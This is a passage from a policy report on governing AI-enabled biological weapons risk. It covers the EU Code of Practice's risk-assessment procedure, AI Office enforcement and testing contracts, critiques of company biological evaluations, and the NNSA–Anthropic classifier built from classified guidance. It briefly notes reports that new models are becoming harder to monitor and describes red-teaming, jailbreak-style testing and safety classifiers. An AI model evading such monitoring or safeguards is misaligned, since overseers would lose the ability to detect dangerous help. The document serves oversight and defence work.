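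The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, wants stricter controls. EESC (2026) recommends requiring a licence to receive products of concern, much as governments do for chemicals that can be made into illegal drugs. A licence would let an authority check a buyer's background, which a DNA supplier may find hard to do.

The Biotech Act is not yet law. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the member governments agreed a position only on an accompanying directive, which covers genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. The biosecurity rules are in the main regulation, and the governments were still exchanging working papers on it on 17 September, according to the Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents. One obstacle, unrelated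 to weapons, is that ministers disagree about whether to give drug companies longer monopolies on some medicines, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

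## How the EU's code for general-purpose models handles biological risk

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a method. A company that signs takes on ten commitments, and the European Commission then focuses on checking whether it keeps them. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but does not guarantee that it will be found compliant. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but under the Act only formal European standards bring that presumption.

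### From the list of risks to the report

The chatbot in the earlier example helped novices make better plans for producing a pathogen. If its developer has signed the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires it first to write a framework, a document explaining how it manages the risks of its models. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five working days.

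The developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of what people believe or do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the four as a mandatory minimum. The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy or the environment, but it decides for itself whether they are systemic.

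The code defines the CBRN risk broadly to include accidents as well as attacks, so it might cover a chatbot whose bad advice led a well-meaning student to release something dangerous. The definition covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the harm they could do.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The tests can include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, much like AISI's. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a real attacker could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The testing team must know the subject, and a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work would normally be enough.

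Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already found acceptable or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal in biology, because few people understand both biological weapons and AI testing. A developer that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

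That decision depends on tiers of capability that the developer has defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer might put "helps novices write a feasible plan" in one tier and "helps novices carry it out" in the next. It must also leave a safety margin, but the code does not specify how much uplift is too much. As CSET points out, developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Two companies could therefore make opposite decisions from the same trial result and both comply with the code.

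If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to hold the model back or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Safeguards could include removing dangerous material from the training data, blocking harmful answers or limiting access to vetted users. The developer must also protect the model from theft, with defences that can at least withstand a private group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of €1 million. Many states could spend far more, and they are also the attackers most likely to have the laboratories to make use of a stolen model.

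By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a report with the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each test, and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer can redact only what its own country's national security laws require. It can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version first. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, object that regulators may learn of a new danger too late. In our example, the AI Office might first read about the novices on the day the chatbot goes on sale.

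After release, the developer has to report serious incidents. Once it learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These limits seem poorly suited to an infectious disease. If cases doubled every three days, they would multiply about tenfold in ten days and 32-fold in 15. Health authorities would probably notice the outbreak first, but they wouldn't necessarily know that an AI model had played a part. An attack that crippled hospitals might fall under the two-day limit, but by then a report would be much less useful as an early warning.

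### No special rule for biology

The chapter mentions biology only in the definition of CBRN risk, in a list of dangerous capabilities, and in an introductory passage that encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks without weakening useful biomedical abilities. None of the ten commitments is about biology. Cybersecurity, by contrast, has its own deadline for reporting incidents and a commitment on protecting models from theft.

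Developers must use capability tiers for all four compulsory risks, which include CBRN threats and loss of control. For other risks, they can use different criteria if capability tiers aren't suitable. The requirement applies equally to biological risk and loss of control.

The code sensibly sets out a general procedure, since a rule about particular biological tests could be out of date within a year. But it leaves the hard questions to each company. It also covers only general-purpose models, which excludes most biological AI models.

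Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) challenge this exclusion in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They trace which steps toward a biological weapon ESM3, a protein-design model, could help with, and conclude that its developer should have to assess and reduce the risks of misuse. They also think the AI Act is ambiguous about whether it covers such models. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* finds a contradiction between the Act and the Commission's guidelines. The Act's criteria for identifying models with systemic risk mention biological sequences, while the guidelines exclude models that generate only such sequences. The two can be reconciled, because a chatbot that can also design proteins would satisfy both, but the guidelines greatly reduce the number of models to which that part of the Act could apply.

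### Six risks become four

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN threats, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. According to Torchio and Goodger, the second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", and critics complained that this made serious concerns such as discrimination optional. The third draft kept the two tiers but renamed the lower one.

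The final version drops the label for the second tier of risks, but developers must still assess four risks in every case and can decide that the others are not systemic. Torchio and Goodger, who welcome the final version because they think it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, are therefore only partly right.

CBRN threats stayed on the main list throughout. By the counting rule used earlier, their share rose from one in six (17%) to one in four (25%), but only because the list got shorter.

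The legibility explanation does not easily explain why discrimination was dropped from the list. Discrimination is a familiar problem for European institutions, which have equality laws, courts that enforce them and an agency for fundamental rights. Loss of control had no comparable institutions behind it, yet it became compulsory and discrimination did not. The drafters may have thought that other parts of the AI Act, such as its rules on hiring software, already dealt with discrimination. Even so, whether institutions already handled a risk did not determine whether it was on the list.

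### Drafters and signatories

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part from July 2024, including companies, academics, campaigners and member states, and sent over 1,600 written submissions. Nine of the experts were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. None of the nine was known mainly for work on biological weapons.

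Companies also had a strong influence. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. They add that American officials tried to influence the discussions and that the Commission became less open in the final months. They still consider the result an acceptable compromise.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers biological risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still requires Meta to assess biological risk.

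No Chinese company was among the first signatories. This may be a bigger gap than Meta's refusal, because Chinese developers release many of the most capable open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

### Questions but no orders

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then, it has been able to fine companies, although they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

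The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to many developers of general-purpose models in August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of developers at more than 30 and dates the requests slightly later. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing biological misuse.

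The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel when they finished the text. Such a channel could be valuable for biological risk, since a company's own biologists may be the only people who know that a test went badly.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's hacking incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

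Uuk also describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had taken none of those steps by then. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This is a serious weakness for biology because, although the AI Office can rerun a set of test questions fairly easily, to check an uplift study it would have to recruit its own novices and spend weeks or months on the trial.

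### Buying expertise

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole AI Act. The office was well short of this, with 36 people in its evaluation unit. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the Commission to recruit as AISI does, with its own headhunters, higher pay and quick decisions. They also warned that AI Office staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

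In May 2025 the Commission invited outside organisations to bid for some of the work. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the total at €9 million. SamuelK, a procurement adviser who wanted AI safety groups to apply, listed the value of each part in a LessWrong forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025).

| Part of the contract | Value | Share |
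|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 22% |
| CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Discrimination and other social risks | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The contract gives CBRN threats and loss of control equal funding, although the legibility explanation would lead us to expect more for CBRN threats, which existing institutions already handle. The amounts are also small. The €1.8 million for CBRN covers three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or €600,000 a year for all four.

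A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, won the CBRN part. The group's other members are SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). GovAI is one of three subcontractors, and its task is to work out how attacks might happen.

The group will hold workshops with the AI Office to develop scenarios and thresholds, brief officials on new developments, and try to assess how much models could help people who intend harm. The European Commission's contract notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, also calls for new tests that only the Commission will have. Keeping the tests secret prevents companies from preparing a model for them and keeps the questions out of its training data.

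SecureBio is responsible for the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). It will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats those tests miss. It will also measure how well human experts do, so that the AI Office can tell whether a model's score is high. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar work from CAISI. The EU and the US therefore get part of their biological testing from the same small organisation, so their tests are more likely to cover the same dangers and have the same gaps.

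The AI Office also has advice from a lead scientific adviser, appointed to support its testing, and a panel of independent scientists, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that can warn it about particular models. The Joint Research Centre has studied standard tests for the code's four compulsory risks. It considers these tests still immature and recommends saving the most expensive ones for models that give some reason for concern. This is sensible for an office with little money, but it depends on the cheaper tests being good enough to identify those models.

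### GovAI's three criticisms

The most detailed criticism of how the code deals with biology is GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026. The paper argues that companies have too much freedom over how they test for biological risk, record the results and report them to the AI Office. GovAI knows the code well because one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the Safety and Security chapter. It also has an interest in the matter, since it is a subcontractor to the AI Office and some of the paper's proposals would create more of the work GovAI does.

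Its first criticism is that nobody can properly compare biological tests from different companies, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats vary. For example, Anthropic's uplift figure of 2.53 compares levels of performance, while AISI's figure of 4.7 compares odds, so the larger number need not mean more uplift. The two studies also used different tasks and scoring.

GovAI's second complaint is that companies mostly test the version of a model that they release to everyone. Some also have trusted access programmes, which give vetted users such as vaccine researchers a version with fewer safeguards. The code lists restricting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard, but GovAI is right that it can also create risk, because a vetted scientist could have malicious plans or lose control of an account. The code's definition of a "model" includes versions with few safeguards,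 so companies arguably have to assess these programmes already. But a company that tests only for novices using jailbreaks could miss the threat from an attacker with stolen credentials.

The third complaint is that the AI Office can't easily see how companies watch for biological dangers, who hears about a worrying finding, and what happens next. Suppose a company catches a user asking for help to make a virus more dangerous, and closes the account. Nobody was harmed, so this is not a serious incident under the code. At most it is a "near miss", which the company might have to address in the next update of its report on the model. It only has to complete that update "within a reasonable amount of time".

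GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- Companies should assess the biological risks of trusted access programmes.
- They should have procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, passing on warnings and reporting incidents.
- They should report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to break them.
- They should link each capability threshold to a named response. The code already requires a description of the safeguards for each tier, but only a "high-level" one.
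- They should report biological uplift in a standard format.

The last of these is probably the easiest to achieve. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) had already proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and the FAR.AI group must produce a reporting template for the AI Office under its contract. Reporting on safeguards will be harder to standardise. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found in June 2026 that there was no agreed way to judge whether safeguards worked.

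The European Commission's later guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), bears on the third complaint. It explains how companies should divide up the work of overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks, which should make it clearer who inside a company has to act on a bad result. The guidance deals with systemic risks in general, and it came out only nine days after GovAI's criticism, so it is unlikely to be a reply.

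Companies could adopt many of GovAI's proposals voluntarily, but some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a change to the code. The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so a review is due by the summer of 2027.

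## Access to classified weapons expertise

A standard reporting format would let the AI Office compare companies' biological tests, but it would not show whether the companies were testing for the right things. Government weapons laboratories employ some of the people best placed to judge this, and part of what those people know is classified. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, argued that testing for some dangers needs expertise only the US federal government has, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). If she is right about biology, the EU is at a serious disadvantage, because its central institutions have no weapons laboratory.

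### Where secret knowledge could help

Government testers have five tasks when they assess whether a new chatbot would help a small group make a weapon. Secret knowledge could matter for each task.

1. Choose the threat. A lone amateur needs different help from a state laboratory, so the same model could be dangerous in one case and useless in the other. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift has no clear meaning until testers specify who the attacker is and what they have. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying and where they get stuck.
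2. Write the questions. The best questions are about the steps that really stop people, and someone who has studied past weapons programmes may know which steps those are. But such questions could also guide an attacker, so they become sensitive themselves.
3. Grade the answers. Models often give wrong answers that sound right. If the right answer is secret, only people with security clearance can mark the test.
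4. Judge what the score means. A model that gets 80% of the questions right could still be little use to an attacker if the other 20% include the step that defeated earlier programmes.
5. Tell the developer. Most of a company's staff have no clearance. An official who tells them only that the model failed gives them nothing to fix, while one who explains exactly why may break the law.

### Nuclear secrets and biological know-how

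These problems are worst for nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order stopping the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

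Under the Act, a chatbot that worked out part of a weapon design from ordinary physics might produce secret information, and the AI company's own staff could not properly check it for accuracy.

No comparable law covers biology. US officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, such as an intelligence report or a defence laboratory's results, but most research on pathogens is in scientific journals. The sensitive knowledge is which published methods work and what skilled people do that the papers omit. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling the material needed to make them, while biological agents occur in nature and multiply. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers to making biological weapons, and many people at universities are skilled in biology.

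Governments probably still know some things about biological weapons that universities do not. The old American and British programmes studied how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, work that few academics would want to do and no ethics board would approve. This classified knowledge is therefore likely to be most useful for judging the later steps of an attack.

Secretly testing what AI models know about biological weapons also carries a diplomatic risk. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans developing these weapons but allows research on defending against them, and outsiders can struggle to tell the two apart. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), President Biden's October 2024 memorandum told the agencies planning classified biological tests to include safeguards against the tests being mistaken for work on offensive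 weapons. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so secretly testing a chatbot's knowledge of them raises less suspicion.

The memorandum's deadlines reflected how much further ahead work on nuclear risks was than work on biological ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The agencies responsible for classified biological tests had 210 days to write a plan.

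### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

In April 2024, before the memorandum, NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in such an environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Axios reported that Anthropic withheld the findings because of the subject.

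Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company's staff learned what to look for without being told the secrets. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, written at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

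The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures reveal what the test consisted of. All the errors were harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must equal 5.2% of the harmful share:

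*harmful share = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% = 73%*

If there were 300 conversations, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless. No false alarms in 81 tries is encouraging, but the true rate could still be nearly 4%. On a real service almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose 10 in 10,000 such conversations are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the harmful ones and also flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong.

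The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. Some flagged users were only discussing news from the Middle East, which became clear when a second system reviewed several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The NNSA's work on the classifier for Claude is the best public example of secret expertise improving an AI company's safeguards. The agency knew which risks to look for, could grade the model's answers and found a lawful way to share useful information. But the public still does not know what Claude could do before the classifier existed, or whether the invented conversations covered the most dangerous subjects.

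### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos, one of the NNSA's laboratories, took on a biological study with OpenAI. It needed much less secrecy and produced a weaker result.

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study to test whether GPT-4o could help people with safe laboratory tasks through vision and voice. The study would include experts and novices (OpenAI, 2024). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the Energy Department brought unique data, powerful computers and a suitable workforce to such work, and that the laboratory had set up a group to assess AI risks.

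Romero-Severson and colleagues published a smaller study 17 months later. Its ten participants were all laboratory employees with no experience of practical biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The researchers had dropped the version of the AI with sound and video because volunteers found it distracting and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none.

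Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time, so the study is weak evidence on whether o1 helped. Staff also gave hints to volunteers who were stuck, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should describe how people use AI rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and tasks vary too much. That seems too pessimistic. Two months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a real laboratory. The results suggest that high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help with laboratory work. Participants in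 both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because techniques are easier to show than to describe. Participants who used the models more did no better, whereas in AISI's internal studies the novices who used them more did do better. The difference could come from the tasks or the models.

The published Los Alamos study required no secret knowledge. The laboratory contributed volunteers, equipment, biologists and an ethics board, all of which a large university has. Its researchers may have run other tests in secret, but the public part of the collaboration is weak evidence that biological tests need a weapons laboratory.

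### Who can draw on secret expertise

| Testing body | Sources of weapons expertise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | National laboratories, the Pentagon and other agencies | Depends on other agencies' help |
| AISI (UK) | Dstl, the security services and its own vetted staff | Few virologists can qualify for the highest clearance |
| AI Office (EU) | Contractors, and member states that choose to help | No right to national secrets |

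CAISI has the broadest access. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI's agreements with companies also allow tests in classified settings. Scientists at the weapons laboratories can try models themselves, too. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*, the company has put reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer that the NNSA's laboratories share.

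The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has access to fewer experts, but some of them work in the same team as the people who build the tests. In its job advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, AISI asks for someone who can tell "scientifically meaningful" answers from those that merely sound plausible. The virologist would help to design the tests, interpret the results and explain them to ministers and officials. AISI therefore wants one person to do most of the work that an American tester might have to request from several agencies.

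A recruit in the UK needs two levels of clearance. The lower level, Security Check, normally requires five years of UK residence, and Developed Vetting typically requires around ten. A German virologist who moved to London in 2020 would normally qualify for the first but might have to wait until 2030 for the second. Developed Vetting also involves interviews and checks on finances and private life, which usually take months. Companies release new models several times a year, so more than one could come out before a recruit sees any secret material. The United States has a similar problem. Its government's new review process allows at most 30 days with a model before release, so only people who already have clearance can help much in that time.

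In the EU, each member state vets its own citizens, including those who work for the Commission, but clearance alone does not give them access to national secrets. The AI Office may therefore know less than CAISI or AISI about what to ask a model, even after using its power to demand the model's weights.

Allies can share only some of their classified expertise with each other. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing it on. If AISI wrote a test using American intelligence, it would need American consent before giving the test to the AI Office. A 1958 treaty lets the United States share information about nuclear weapon design with Britain, but the EU's institutions have no such agreement. Contractors face the same restrictions. SecureBio works for both CAISI and the AI Office, but an employee who learned an American secret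 while working for CAISI could not use it openly in work for the AI Office.

The practical way round these limits is to share something less sensitive than the secret itself, as the NNSA did with its list. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells the US government about its findings, according to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*. A general conclusion, such as that a model has become much better at a certain kind of task, is easier to share than the test behind it.

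### The cost of secrecy

AISI's research agenda discloses more about some risks than others. AISI says some of its methods and aims are too sensitive to publish. The agenda describes its work on cyberattacks in some detail, including more than 80 automated tests. AISI says in a footnote that the agenda will not cover its work on "dual-use science", which includes biology and chemistry. AISI has published biological results elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check whether its questions are good or whether it has missed an important danger.

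In August 2026, the US government decided not to publish its framework for reviewing AI models before release. The framework stems from a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which calls for classified tests of hacking abilities and lets officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". There are good reasons to keep those tests secret, but fewer to hide the rules for the review. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". People who had heard about the framework told Axios that it did not clearly define a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). If so, the public cannot tell whether a dangerous biological ability would count as one.

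Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that people can see and question what it does (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). This would help with the rules and the general conclusions, but the agency would still have to keep the most dangerous questions and answers secret, as AISI does.

Outsiders have already found weaknesses in a company's biological tests, which they could not have done if the tests had been secret. After Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. But the reviewers noted that this judgement might rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. They estimated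 that on one automated test, the people Anthropic compared with the model had two to ten times its resources, which could make the model look weaker than it was. They also complained that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biological and chemical conclusions.

### Tests built without secrets

The same safety report shows how much private groups can do. Anthropic used two long virology tasks that it had developed with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. It also used the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which includes questions about images. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics compared the model with 57 people on a biological design problem. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and has been moving from testing what a model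 knows towards testing whether it gives people dangerous new abilities.

These tests have some links to classified work. Deloitte and Signature Science also work for the US government, and Anthropic's testers included specialists in biological and chemical defence. Such people cannot reveal secrets from earlier jobs, but what they learned there may still affect their judgement.

In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the judges could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise used no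 weapons secrets, but it bears directly on whether AI can make up for missing expertise. However, it was very small and involved planning a defence rather than carrying out an attack.

Grading the model's help was harder. Anthropic asked experts to rate it from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Of the three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on this scale, and the third gave it 0. Classified documents might settle some disagreements of this kind, but the obvious first step would be to ask more chemists.

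Anthropic wrote in the report that it could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, but it applied its stricter safeguards anyway. A company can therefore act on open evidence even when that evidence is inconclusive.

### Whether access is the main obstacle

For nuclear weapons, access to secret expertise is probably the main obstacle, because a company cannot lawfully find out whether many of a model's answers are right. The case is much weaker for biology, where participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable thought the main shortage was of up-to-date evidence. One observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models built in 2022. The Los Alamos study had the same problem, since newer models had overtaken o1 by the time it appeared, and a security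 clearance does not make laboratory trials faster.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the open research, also found mixed results from laboratory tasks. In one of the more positive results, junior researchers edited genes successfully with help from an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. The studies differ in their tasks, models and participants, so larger trials and common methods would do more than secret intelligence to explain why the results disagree.

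The strongest argument for government expertise in biology is that officials may need secret intelligence to choose which threats to test for. In a briefing for Congress, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* criticized the government for giving no guidance on which risks threaten national security and matter most to test for. Without that guidance, private testers can write excellent questions about the wrong danger. Officials can announce their choice without revealing the intelligence behind it. With its list, the NNSA has already turned secret knowledge into something a company can use.

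The NNSA could do this partly because it was the obvious agency to ask about nuclear weapons. For biology, several agencies would have to agree on a list, each with its own secrets to protect. Companies also had less reason to wait for a list, because they could build biological safeguards from published science, which they could not safely do for nuclear weapon design.

Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the legibility explanation. They had the clearest owner, the most secret expertise and a working safeguard by August 2025, yet governments have worried more about AI and biology. This is probably because nuclear material is scarce and well guarded, so a chatbot's advice removes less of the obstacle. Officials seem to have given more weight to what an attacker could do with the information than to how well their own institutions understood the weapon.

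## Influences from outside the security institutions

AI companies, wealthy donors and a British prime minister, all outside the biodefense apparatus, urged governments to take AI biological risk seriously. If their pressure alone was enough, the older security institutions may have mattered much less than the legibility explanation assumes. But an influence that reached all three governments equally can explain only what they have in common, not why Britain spent more than the United States on testing models or why only the EU can fine a developer.

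### Companies with lists of their own

AI companies categorized the dangers of their models before most governments did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six weeks before Biden's executive order on AI. The policy set out which safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable, and listed the ability to give instructions for building bioweapons as an example of a dangerous capability. In December, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that tracked four kinds of risk, one of which was CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Google DeepMind made biosecurity one of the four risk areas in its framework in May 2024.

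OpenAI's other three categories were cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. Together, the four match the four compulsory risks in the EU's code almost exactly. Officials who needed a list quickly could find one that the companies had already written, but the match doesn't prove that the code's drafters copied OpenAI. They began with a longer list and kept manipulation on it after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own in April 2025.

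Companies also control much of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, which only it could have discovered. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked those users voluntarily and that no law would have stopped them.

The British government learned early that it depended on the AI companies for access to their models. In May 2023 Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise his government access to their models before release. Officials then asked for the models' weights, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies refused, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides agreed that testing would take place through a chat interface, that the companies would keep no logs of it, and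 that testers would enter nothing classified. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give detailed advice on one can do the same for a dangerous one.

Critics suspect that AI companies had a selfish reason to talk about catastrophes. If fear of bioweapons led to licences for advanced AI, large companies could afford to comply and small rivals might not. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this argument in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to require licences. Raji also feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, privacy and copyright, where rules would cost the leading companies more.

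Supporters of rules for the most advanced models usually reply that the rules burden only the companies that build those models. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, told Politico that such rules would give smaller developers an advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

The industry later paid to lobby against AI laws, which makes it hard to believe the simplest version of the charge, that companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a lobbying campaign that began in 2025, with political funds of $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs one of the main groups, Leading the Future.

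A narrower version of the charge remains plausible, because a company can welcome official concern about bioweapons and still oppose binding rules. Voluntary tests require little of it, and DNA screening, the most popular proposal in Congress, would put the burden on other businesses.

Company influence helps explain the similarities between the three governments' approaches more than their differences. The same few companies lobbied all three, but the EU adopted rules backed by fines, while the United States and Britain made voluntary agreements.

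### Money for experts and the people it placed

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its followers count pandemics and advanced AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known funder in both fields, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

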